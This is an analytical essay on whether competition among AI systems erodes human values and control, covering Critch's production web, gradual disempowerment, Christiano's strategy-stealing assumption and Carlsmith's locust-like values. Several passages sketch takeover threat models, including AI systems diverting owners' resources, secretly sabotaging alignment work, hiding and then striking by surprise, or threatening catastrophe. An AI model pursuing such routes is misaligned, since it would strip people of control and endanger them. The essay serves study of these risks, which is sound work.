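Bostrom's fitness-maximisers win by multiplying. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) describes how competition can also harm a fixed group of people with ordinary motives. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farmer runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. If every farmer reasons the same way, pollution wipes out all their profits.

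Alexander named this kind of pressure after Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice. He gave four reasons why it has not already destroyed everything people value: people sometimes have resources to spare, physical limits restrict what anyone can sacrifice to win, people can coordinate, and many competitions reward serving people, since companies need customers and elected governments need voters. He expected technology to weaken most of these protections. Millidge has replied that competition itself often produces cooperation.

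Dafoe's account of value erosion (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI developers, companies and states, which can change their conduct under pressure without anyone dying or reproducing. On this account, a value can erode when it trades off against competitive performance and competition is intense. Both conditions are matters of degree and can vary between values. Honesty may put a company at very little disadvantage if its customers can check its claims, while leisure may put it at a large one.

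Neither Alexander's argument nor Dafoe's assumes that AI systems have strange aims of their own. Later writers took up the same idea and asked how much protection customers and voters would still provide once machines could do everything people do.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. The story begins with management software that analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

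Highly automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with factories that can make almost anything to form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

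Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its real objective is contained in a large network of parameters that developers tuned for good business results and that nobody fully understands. The companies sell people an abundance of cheap goods. They stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and auditors can then learn little about what they do. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts can't help, because competition law addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are getting very good prices. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to live but machines don't.

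Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All the versions end the same way, because the pressure to produce remains no matter who takes each step. Critch compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant: if one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. Repairing one AI system or closing one company might achieve little, so he also recommended reducing the competitive pressure.

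The weakest step in the story is that the companies end up doing things their owners don't want. An automated company that served its shareholders faithfully could trade just as fast as the others and would spend its profits as they wished. It might still damage the air that everyone shares, as the fish farmers damaged their lake, but its owners would then share an overwhelming interest in a rule against it. Critch's ending requires either software that departs from its owners' wishes or owners who can't agree on such a rule even when their lives depend on it.

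### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of the argument. It gives two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of the second reason is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need human workers.

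In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, mostly with wages they earn because companies need their work. If AI systems do that work instead, workers lose this income unless something else replaces it.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police would not refuse, and they could also predict protests.

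Cultures depend on people as well. In the past, a destructive custom could do only limited harm, because groups that adopted it tended to fail. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could flourish while ruining the people who live under it.

Problems in one institution can spread to the others. If the government supports people who have lost their wages, they rely on it for income, but it no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. All of this can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from an extreme one, in which they can no longer afford food and land.

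The best real-world evidence for this view is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil or similar income. Such governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Norwegians still work and pay tax, though, so their experience doesn't show what would happen to a state that didn't need its people. The evidence supports the claim that dependence on citizens is one cause of good government, but not the claim that good government would collapse without it.

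### Would owners stay in charge?

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which the researcher Tom Davidson argued that the economic argument confuses wages with income. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the machines and receive the profits. Aligned AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition among copies might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson concluded that power would probably concentrate in a small group of people, which he considers a serious danger, but he did not see why that group would lose control too.

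Davidson asked how the leaders of the United States and China, and the heads of a few AI companies, could drift into powerlessness if each had an honest, superintelligent adviser. Their advisers would warn them of the danger, they would badly want to avoid it, and there would be few enough of them to strike a deal. He guessed that all humans losing power, even with technical alignment solved, was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

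Kulveit answered in the comments that legal ownership may not bring real control. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. In the Middle Ages the king had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. Today it still collects in the king's name, but he has no such power. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution, with the people nominally in charge approving whatever it does. He also argued that property rights depend on the state to enforce them. Another commenter added that a worker who is robbed can earn more money, whereas someone who lives only on savings may starve.

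The history of kings supports Kulveit's view less than he suggests. As another participant pointed out, Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and James II was overthrown, and later British kings gave up their powers knowing what had happened to these three. Monarchs mostly lost power because others forced them to give it up. A similar transfer to AI systems would look more like an ordinary takeover than a slow drift.

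Culture may be a stronger basis for Kulveit's position. Davidson argued that people with money would still decide which books, films and ideas succeed. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want, and that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence billionaires. A more hopeful participant suggested that the French court read Voltaire partly because so few writers who supported the aristocracy were as witty. He thought AI could make entertaining writing so cheap that even a poorly funded campaign for human interests would find an audience.

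Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. The AI systems don't try to seize power, but they have aims of their own. To stay competitive, owners have to use systems that give them a little of what they want but divert more than 99% of the resources to the systems' own aims. People prefer AI systems that flatter them, and they adopt beliefs according to which none of this is a loss. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such a large cultural change unlikely.

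This story depends on AI systems staying partly aligned for years, which Davidson doubted would happen. Owners could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and fairly well-aligned systems would probably make progress. If the systems secretly sabotaged the work, that would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Kulveit rejected the premise, saying his argument holds even when an AI does what its developer wants and approves.

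The disagreement is partly about what counts as disempowerment. If a hundred people end up owning everything, everyone else has lost their influence as completely as if machines had taken it. But those hundred people would still direct the economy according to their values, so competition would not have removed every human aim.

### Would people notice and push back?

Davidson thought a gradual problem would leave time to respond, with help from better AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit counted the hope that future aligned AI will handle the problem among several common ways of avoiding the subject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats dependence as permanent disempowerment only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People delegate decisions all the time without meeting this test, because they can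 still change the rules or take the decisions back.

People could lose control without anyone choosing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this loss as the accumulation of many local decisions to delegate, each often reasonable on its own. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments rushing to rescue industries near collapse while neglecting a slower decline in people's economic role. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that public understanding is already too poor for people to recognise the problem. These works explain how people could fail to notice the loss, but none measures how likely that is.

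The first losses may also be hard to blame on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that period, some people would gain from the technology while others lost, which could make a united response harder.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. Their account includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it. People react to what they think a technology means for them, often before its full effects arrive. Some form movements, others form opposing movements, and countries respond differently. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause major conflict.

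His objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline hard to believe, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could make protest less effective by helping governments predict and suppress it. Much would therefore depend on when people objected, since a general strike or soldiers' refusal to follow orders is a powerful threat only while the economy and the army still need people.

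## The view that good values can compete as well as any others

Hanson and Bostrom both assume that an agent who cares about something besides winning will be worse at winning. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that an agent who wants a good future can still gather money, computing power and allies the same way a ruthless rival does, and then use them for its own purposes. Christiano thought this plausible enough to be a default assumption, but he listed eleven ways it could fail.

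### What the assumption claims

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, having an extra mark on the board never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof doesn't specify which moves the first player should make, but it shows that she is not at a disadvantage.

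Christiano's assumption is likewise about which strategies exist, so it doesn't require anyone to watch a rival and imitate it. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later how to use it, as with money. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

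Christiano took his main argument from Jessica Taylor, who had written about coalitions in games where players compete for a fixed total. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each can expect to end up with as much as the AI, so the humans together keep 99% on average. If the contest had a single winner, a human group would win 99 times out of 100.

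The assumption is about each side's share of the world's resources, not the total. Two rivals who copy each other's weapons programmes may keep their original shares of a much poorer world. Christiano therefore allows for a great deal of negative-sum competition, and denies only that it puts good values at a special disadvantage.

### An example with a 60 to 40 split

Suppose Ada owns 60 units of resources and Ben owns 40. Ben wants to fill the universe with paperclips, while Ada wants to decide later. Ben's best strategy is to reinvest everything, which doubles his holdings every year. Ada can do the same. After ten years she has 61,440 units and Ben has 40,960, so she still owns 60% of the total and can spend it on whatever she has come to value.

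Taylor's symmetry argument applies less neatly here, because 60 is not a multiple of 40. Ada can match Ben with 40 of her units and has 20 left over. She keeps her 60% if those 20 grow at the same rate as the rest, and she is still level with Ben if they are useless.

The result depends on four conditions: similar starting technology, aligned AI, patience and secure property. The table changes one of them at a time.

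| Change to the example | Ada after ten years | Ben after ten years | Ada's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61,440 | 40,960 | 60% |
| Better technology gives Ben one extra doubling | 61,440 | 81,920 | 43% |
| Ada's AI diverts half her final holdings to aims of its own | 30,720 | 40,960 | 30% |
| Ada spends some of her income, so she grows by 90% a year instead of 100% | 36,786 | 40,960 | 47% |
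| Ben seizes a third of Ada's holdings at the end | 40,960 | 61,440 | 40% |

Ada loses her majority in the eighth year because of her spending, even though it looks harmless at first. Christiano considered a similar case, in which an AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence. He regarded this as a one-time loss that a majority could partly recover, for example by taxing savers. Ada's loss grows for as long as she keeps spending and Ben keeps growing, so she loses less if she stops earlier.

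Property is the most fragile of the four conditions. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that an AI with 1% of resources might hide, then kill everyone else before they knew it existed. Humans could in principle have done the same, but only if they had known they had an enemy. The condition therefore holds only if a small power can't destroy a large one by surprise.

Another reader wondered how humans would come to hold 99% of resources, since the usual fear is that developers fail to align AI and lose most of their resources to it. The 99% assumption better fits a gradual, multipolar takeoff, in which most developers might have aligned AI while a few, by accident or malice, released systems with other aims.

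### Failures that Christiano expected

Christiano considered a failure of alignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If every very capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for someone who wanted paperclips but useless for anyone else.

Some of the other failures Christiano describes arise because human values depend on living humans. People need food, air and time to work out what they want, so an AI that needs none of these can threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. Machines also rely on complicated infrastructure, and Christiano allowed that they might turn out to be more vulnerable than people. In an extreme case, humans could be stored and revived later, though he thought this was very unlikely to be necessary.

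An enemy could also redirect an AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by speaking to people only in tightly controlled settings, but few people would accept such a life. Persuasion might favour some values over others. For example, it could be easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to convince them to pursue something subtle, and people with subtle values can't copy a strategy that works only for simple ones. Christiano thought this imbalance was more important than the danger to Paul, because it could matter before anyone has powerful AI.

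Threats are also hard to copy. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't credibly make the same threat because it has far more to lose. An agent that doesn't mind extinction can also use productive but dangerous technology that others avoid. Christiano doubted that willingness to use such technology would matter much, because causing extinction on purpose seems easier than causing it by accident. He had no firm view about threats.

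AIs might also cooperate more easily than humans do. If their aims are simple enough to write down, several of them could agree on an exact compromise and pursue it together. Humans who haven't yet decided what they want would need institutions to manage their shared gains. Taylor's 99 human groups might therefore be less efficient than a single coalition of AIs. Christiano thought people's existing ways of sharing flexible resources were good enough to keep this disadvantage small.

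Two of the failures on Christiano's list don't require AI. The first is that people may be unable to control what later generations do. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future, for example, had no reliable way to have them carried out. Christiano was fairly relaxed about this, partly because he thinks later generations deserve their turn, and partly because machines may soon make most decisions, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. The second is that institutions can pursue agendas that none of their members hold. If large groups work best when they chase simple measures of success, society may end up chasing them too. This resembles Critch's production web, though Christiano expected institutions to stay weaker than people for some time. His list also included the odd possibility that much of our influence runs through simulations of civilisations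 like ours, which he didn't think clearly favoured either side. The remaining item was the human habit of spending on the present, as Ada does.

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credited with the points about uneven persuasion and about AIs cooperating more easily, saw a more fundamental problem. Christiano wanted AI to be corrigible, meaning that it keeps its user in control and accepts correction. But users make mistakes, and Dai expected an AI that respects those mistakes to lose to one that plans far ahead with superhuman skill. A user who can't understand a complex strategy also can't ask their own AI to copy it. Christiano answered that he imagined the user saying something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company", and leaving the AI to work out how.

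This answer preserves the assumption, but it depends heavily on what "stay in control" means. Ada would delegate nearly all of her strategy to her AI and rely on it to judge correctly whether she was still in charge. Human control and competitive strength may be compatible, but only if alignment works very well.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He added that a majority can both copy a minority and prevent it from doing something harmful.

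### Values that restrict how an agent competes

Carlsmith accepts that strategy stealing works well in the case that inspired it, where a utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and a paperclip maximiser can behave identically until the last step, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. But many people also care about what they do along the way. If the most effective strategy involves deception, exploitation or tyranny, a good agent has to give up some of its values to use it.

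People often argue that good values can compete because free societies have outcompeted dictatorships. Carlsmith objects that this record covers only about a century and a small number of political systems, so other, much less pleasant arrangements might be more competitive. His objection is a reason for doubt, but it isn't evidence that tyranny wins. The record is still some evidence that good values can compete, though it comes from a period when every state needed human workers.

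A comment on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes two meanings of "values", which helps explain why people disagree about whether good values can compete. The word can mean the habits by which a creature or culture survives and spreads, such as hard work or loyalty to kin, or goals that have nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. An agent with goals of the second kind can change its strategy and keep its values. But a traditional culture's values largely consist of its way of life, so adopting a rival's strategy may amount to giving them up.

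Carlsmith noted that an agent that saves time by reflecting less may be making a mistake. It may have the same deepest values as its more careful rival, and would have rejected its own plan if it had thought about it. It would normally realize this with time, but it may win the competition first.

Christiano did not worry much about delay because stars last so long that a civilisation colonising space a few decades later would lose only a tiny part of what is available. That is true for a civilisation with no rivals. But if whoever reaches a star system first keeps it, a careful civilisation could lose most of its share by waiting those few decades, even though the total would hardly change.

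Members of Carlsmith's audience pressed him on whether such handicaps mainly affect good values. He conceded that a bad agent could also have its own moral rules to follow or frail creatures to protect. He called his method "a little cheat-sy" because he could search every possible set of values for one that beats goodness, even though the real world may never produce that competitor. There is also no single ranking of competitors, because the winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

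These concessions narrow the problem considerably. Christiano's argument requires good values to match only the rivals that are likely to arise and grow. Carlsmith still thinks that moral limits on ruthlessness would matter against many rivals, and that one kind of rival deserves special attention.

### Why nobody can buy off a locust

Carlsmith illustrates locust-like values, which treat growth and consumption as ends in themselves, with a race from galaxy to galaxy. When the locusts reach a galaxy, they burn it as fast as they can to travel 1% faster to the next one. Nobody who wanted the galaxy for something else would do this, and even a paperclip maximiser would rather turn it into paperclips. A rival can therefore copy the locusts' strategy only by destroying what it was competing for.

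The usual way to avoid a wasteful race is to agree not to race. Suppose a galaxy holds 100 units of usable matter, and two equal rivals burn 80 of them in a race and divide the remaining 20, so each gets 10. If they agreed to split the galaxy without racing, each would get 50. A paperclip maximiser should accept, because it could make five times as many paperclips. But a locust wants the 80 units burned, so the agreement would deprive it of what it values. Carlsmith notes that an arms race with locusts has the same problem, since they would enjoy building the weapons.

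Setting a good example doesn't help against a locust either. Two agents who would both like to cooperate may each hold back in the hope that the other will too. But Carlsmith compares a locust to a "defect bot", a program in game theory that betrays its partner on every turn, so cooperating with it only leaves the cooperator worse off.

Force might still deter a locust. If crossing a border meant certain destruction, a locust that wanted to consume as much as possible over time could have reason to stay on its own side. But this requires an opponent strong enough to defend the border, so it doesn't protect one whom the locusts have already overtaken.

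Hardly anyone would build a locust deliberately, but Carlsmith suggests that agents may drift towards such values gradually. Money and power are useful for almost any purpose, and an agent that starts to want them for their own sake may gain a small advantage over one that stops when it has enough. He cites Nick Land's view that capitalism already pushes in this direction. There may never be a pure locust, but competition could favour whichever agents are most like one. How bad a world of such agents would be is a separate question, and Carlsmith allows that it might contain intelligence, consciousness and some cooperation.

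An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if humanity restrained its own competition and then met an alien civilisation that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that humanity would lose or be drawn into a wasteful arms race, but he suspects that life is too rare for any other civilisation to be close enough for this to matter.

### Cheap defence in space

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures probably require people to prevent or restrain locust-like values, despite the danger of giving anyone that much control. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned this in a comment. He didn't see why anyone should expect competition with locusts to burn most of the resources in space. He put the chance that defence has the advantage there at perhaps 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose around 20% of the future's value on average.

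The second number follows from the first if locusts take almost nothing when defence requires few resources and almost everything otherwise. Both assumptions are simplifications, since locusts could do some damage even in a world that favours defenders, and might leave something behind in one that doesn't. The 80% is one researcher's judgement about technology that nobody has built.

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* presents an argument that defence in space takes few resources, because places are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever arrives first can therefore use a small fraction of the local resources for defence and be fairly safe unless an attacker sends far more. Suppose the settlers of a star system use 2% of its resources for defence and keep 98% for better uses. If an attacker needed ten times the defenders' resources to win,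 each conquest would take a fifth of a star system's resources, and the attacker would also lose whatever the fighting destroyed.

A serious difficulty raised in the same discussion is that the most efficient structures in space may be enormous and unable to dodge an incoming weapon. Their owners would then have to choose between building them and being safe, so defence could take a lot of resources even if the weapons took few.

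Defence also protects only what someone already holds, so Locusts who travel faster would still reach more of the unclaimed stars. The comparison of Locusts and Eudaimonians on Reflective Disequilibrium suggested that careful settlers could still keep a large share if the difference in speed is small. Easy defence would then make that early division last, favouring those who set off in time over those who waited to reflect.

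Greenblatt listed this race to launch probes as a separate way strategy stealing could fail, and added vacuum decay as another. Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If an agent could trigger a change to a more stable state, the change would spread and destroy everything it reached. Greenblatt guessed there is about a 40% chance that some agent in our universe could do this. He treated it separately from his estimate about defence because destroying space wins nobody any resources. But even a tiny power could use it to threaten everyone, and no fortification would protect them.

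He thought each of these failures would be about as destructive as locusts unless people took serious precautions. His 20% estimate therefore covers only one danger of unrestrained competition. He also agreed with Carlsmith that people would need strong precautions against locusts if defence turned out to be weak, or while they were still unsure. The two disagree more about how much value is at stake than about what to do until the answer is known.

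### The cost of checking successors

Strategy stealing faces another problem even if nobody has locust-like values and no one can seize anyone else's property. The argument starts from the familiar claim that an agent that values hard work will gain more resources than one that values pleasure, so its values will spread. Christiano's assumption implies that a sufficiently patient pleasure-lover can prevent this by working just as hard now and enjoying the proceeds later.

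This reply assumes that whoever ends up with the resources will still value pleasure. During a long race, an AI would have to redesign itself many times, or build better AIs to replace it, and each new version might want something different. An agent that wants to preserve its present values has to check every successor before handing over power, while one that is happy for any successor of its own to flourish can skip most of the checks. Carlsmith also lists this advantage for agents that don't mind if their values drift.

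Suppose two lineages of AI start with equal resources. The careless lineage doubles its resources each generation, but 10% of its successors in every generation lose the original values. The careful lineage checks its successors perfectly, which slows its growth to a factor of 1.9 per generation. After twenty generations, the careful lineage holds 26% of all resources. Careless AIs that still have the original values hold 9%, and AIs whose values have changed hold the other 65%.

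Checking was the right choice for an agent that wanted to spread its present values, since those values ended up with nearly three times the resources of the careless lineage's original values. But most of the world's resources belonged to AIs with values that neither founder held. The outcome depends heavily on how much checking slows growth. If it slowed growth only to a factor of 1.98, the careful lineage would hold 45% of all resources after twenty generations.

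Selection doesn't favour complete carelessness in copying, either. A lineage whose habits change at random will soon lose the ones that made it successful, and agents that produce more faithful copies leave more descendants like themselves. The most competitive level of faithfulness probably lies between perfect copying and none. It may be lower when a new kind of mind or an unclaimed region becomes available, since agents then gain more by moving fast, and successors unlike anything built before are harder to check.

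Human history has some parallels. Several countries sent out colonies that later broke away, yet still spread their languages and customs more widely than they would have by keeping everyone at home. Today's most powerful societies aren't the ones that police their citizens' beliefs most strictly. These examples show that loose control can coexist with wide influence. But people have never been able to inspect or duplicate a mind, so the examples are weak evidence of how much effort such checks would take an AI.

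Engineers could avoid the competitive disadvantage of preserving an AI's values by putting its goals in a separate component, which they would leave alone while improving the rest. Current AI systems have no such component. Their goals, so far as they have any, are spread through the same network as their knowledge and skills. Even a separate goal component might not keep its meaning if the rest of the system began to understand the world in different terms.

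The future of AI values could therefore take three forms. In the first, one system improves itself so quickly that it outgrows all its rivals and ends the competition, with its goals unchanged. In the second, many AIs share the world and each designs successors with exactly its own values, so the initial mix of values becomes permanent. In the third, many AIs compete but can't copy their values perfectly, so the mix keeps changing through chance and selection. Christiano's assumption fits the second form well, while Hanson expects something closer to the third. Even the first might not remove selection entirely, because parts of the single ruling system can compete for influence.

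Perfect copying of goals would remove the advantage of careless agents if it also took few resources. In the example, the careful lineage would double each generation like its rival and keep half of all resources indefinitely. Developers can already copy a finished AI model exactly, but a better successor is not an exact copy, so its goals need checking. Perfect checking that took few resources would also preserve bad values as securely as good ones. It would not slow down a locust, whose advantage comes from its goals and not from neglecting to check its successors. The outcome would then depend on who held resources when the technique arrived, and what they wanted.

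## The view that competition produces cooperative, recognisable minds

Christiano asked whether agents with good values can compete successfully, while Beren Millidge began by asking where those values came from. In a keynote at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, he pointed out that harsh competition produced human beings, with their friendships and their sense of justice. He argued that a model in which competition always removes everything of value must therefore contain a mistake.

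### Why one type doesn't replace all the others

Millidge took from "Meditations on Moloch" a bleak picture in which competing AIs all end up alike, each only gathering resources and copying itself. He compared this with plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same from place to place. A great many kinds of plankton exist, though one might expect the single best kind to have replaced all the others.

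He gave several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so improving at one thing usually means getting worse at another, which favours specialists. Each new species also creates openings for others. And when one type becomes very common, its rivals gain more from learning to beat it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. For example, if 90% of AI traders bargain in the same way, a program that exploits their method can profit from it in nine deals out of ten, compared with one in ten if only 10% of traders used that method. The method therefore becomes less profitable as it spreads.

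Plankton are good evidence that competition can sustain variety, but as Millidge acknowledged, they presumably have no values. Variety may still be worth something. Carlsmith suggested that people dislike the idea of a universe full of paperclips partly because it is repetitive, and that a highly competitive world might keep changing, as ecosystems do.

### The drives Millidge expects to recur

Millidge mainly argues that cooperation is a strong way to compete, because a group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. But suppose they play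 ten rounds, and one player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. Against this player, someone who always cooperates gets 30 points, while someone who always cheats gets 14.

Agents who expect to meet again and remember past dealings have a reason to cooperate. That reason weakens if they know which meeting will be the last, because nobody can punish cheating after it. Millidge thinks AIs could cooperate better than people do, partly because they may last indefinitely and forget very little.

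Millidge argues that many human emotions evolved to support this kind of cooperation. Affection and friendship tie an animal to others who will help it when it is in trouble, and anger leads people to punish cheats. He even defends envy, because it turns a group against any member who is becoming strong enough to ignore everyone else. Curiosity and play arise instead because a creature that learns from rewards has to try unfamiliar things to discover better ones. Other mammals show versions of these drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he thinks a world of many AIs could well produce similar drives again.

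People then build more abstract values, such as duty, charity and justice, and teach them to each generation because these values help large numbers of people live and trade together. Millidge argues that liberalism likewise lets people who disagree work together, and that it helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. AI societies might invent something similar. They would also have a head start, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of these values.

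### Slack

Slack means resources beyond what survival requires. Alexander counted it among the things that protect human values from competition, but Millidge doubts it helps much. A population with slack can move away from whatever works best, and nothing then guides its direction. Most changes to a working design make it worse, so he expects slack to lead mainly to drift, and eventually to strange behaviour that people wouldn't value either. Hanson has a similar worry about modern culture.

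One reader of the talk agreed that slack doesn't reliably produce goodness but said that no natural force does, including competition. Millidge mostly accepted this, replying that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but that the result depends on the circumstances. This is a much weaker claim than the talk seemed to make.

His account of slack also leaves out that people use spare resources deliberately. Someone with a free afternoon sees her friends or paints because she already wants to. Slack threatens people's values only if it lasts long enough for their wants to drift, and until then it lets them act on those values more freely. Even if competition created human values, more competition may not be the best way to keep them.

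### When Millidge expects the argument to fail

Millidge said that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, a reason to guard against cheating, memory of past dealings, a way to communicate, and limited computing power. AIs will probably communicate and remember better than people do, but they may not meet the other conditions.

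Equal power matters because cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation. Suppose one player in the ten-round game controls the other's electricity supply, and the weaker player has to keep cooperating. The stronger player then gets 50 points by cheating and 30 by cooperating. Millidge distinguishes an AI that is more powerful than any other from one that is more powerful than all the others combined. A coalition of the others could still restrain the first but not the second.

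AIs may also have less to trade. People want many things at different times, so they can usually find something to exchange. An AI that wants only paperclips for the next million years has much less to offer one that wants only staples.

If AIs could read one another's thoughts directly, they might not need to guard against cheating. Their society would be extremely cooperative, but the many human values that exist to prevent deception would lose their purpose. Millidge thought this might be good.

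Computing power matters to his argument because he sees moral rules as shortcuts. "Don't steal" sums up a long calculation about what usually happens to thieves, and people follow the rule because they can't do the calculation every time. An AI that could do it wouldn't need the rule. It would keep calculating whether to steal, even if it always concluded that it shouldn't.

Another reader argued that an agent doesn't need enormous computing power to abandon a shortcut. People do it all the time, as when someone gives up a calendar she has used for years because a friend shows her a better one. If an AI is honest only out of a habit that has been useful so far, it may drop the habit as soon as honesty stops being useful. This could therefore happen much earlier than Millidge suggests.

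AIs might also stop being separate individuals. Millidge noted that ancient empires were hard to enlarge because a pharaoh's general might want to be pharaoh, and his officials might keep the taxes. An AI could avoid this by sending out copies of itself and staying in constant contact with them. Groups of AIs might also fuse into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined to form animals, and one super-mind might eventually absorb the rest and become a singleton. Millidge hoped that a super-mind would need broadly attractive values to do this, since a mind that didn't care about paperclips would not join one that did.

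A reader pointed out that an AI that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants paperclips, creating a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both could gain from the merger. The merged mind's values would then depend on how much power each AI brought to it, and they needn't appeal to anyone else.

### What a locust-like world might still contain

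Carlsmith considered a harsher case, a world where selection constantly favours locust-like values. He came to regret the word "locust", partly because it makes agents with those values sound like vermin. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a Forethought podcast interview, he explained that the comparison is also misleading. Real locusts are short-sighted, and a cancer kills its host, but agents that won a long contest for the universe would need superb spaceships and a deep understanding of nature.

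Knowledge would survive, at least where it is useful, because good mathematics leads to better science and better science to more power. But Carlsmith found little comfort in a universe full of intricate machines. He thought it mattered more whether the minds in charge had moral status, meaning that their welfare counted for its own sake.

Carlsmith suggests that consciousness comes with the ability to model oneself and the world. If so, it has a fairly good chance of surviving. He also thinks that machines can be conscious in principle, and gives the example of a woman who finds out that her brain is a computer made of gold. The same program running on a silver computer would behave exactly as she does. It would also claim to be conscious through the same steps, none of which involves checking what the computer is made of. Carlsmith concedes that a real brain may not be a computer like this.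 The example also concerns two copies of one program, whereas competition might favour minds that work very differently from ours.

He was less confident about pleasure. It might come with getting what one wants, and a locust-like world could be full of agents that want things. The philosopher Walter Veit links feeling to competence more specifically. Veit argues that animals faced far more trade-offs between possible actions during the Cambrian explosion, when most of the basic animal body plans appeared. In his account, feeling gave them a common currency for comparing actions such as continuing to eat and running away. The theory is controversial, and Veit (2025) defends it against four critical replies in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*.

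If Veit is right, feeling was useful to animals. But a machine might compare its options using plain numbers, and nobody knows whether that would involve any feeling. The common currency also includes pain, so the theory gives as much reason to expect suffering as pleasure in a competitive world.

Beauty seems less likely to survive competition. Some people think beauty is what good function looks like, as in a gazelle that evolution has shaped for running. Carlsmith replied that missiles aren't very beautiful and that factories are only "okay". Even a graceful machine may have little value if nobody enjoys looking at it.

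Of the values at issue, cooperation is the most closely connected to power, for the reasons Millidge gives. Carlsmith allows that competition might reward some cooperation, but observes that "people aren't nice to the weak". Strong agents could keep their alliances with each other while showing no mercy to anyone else.

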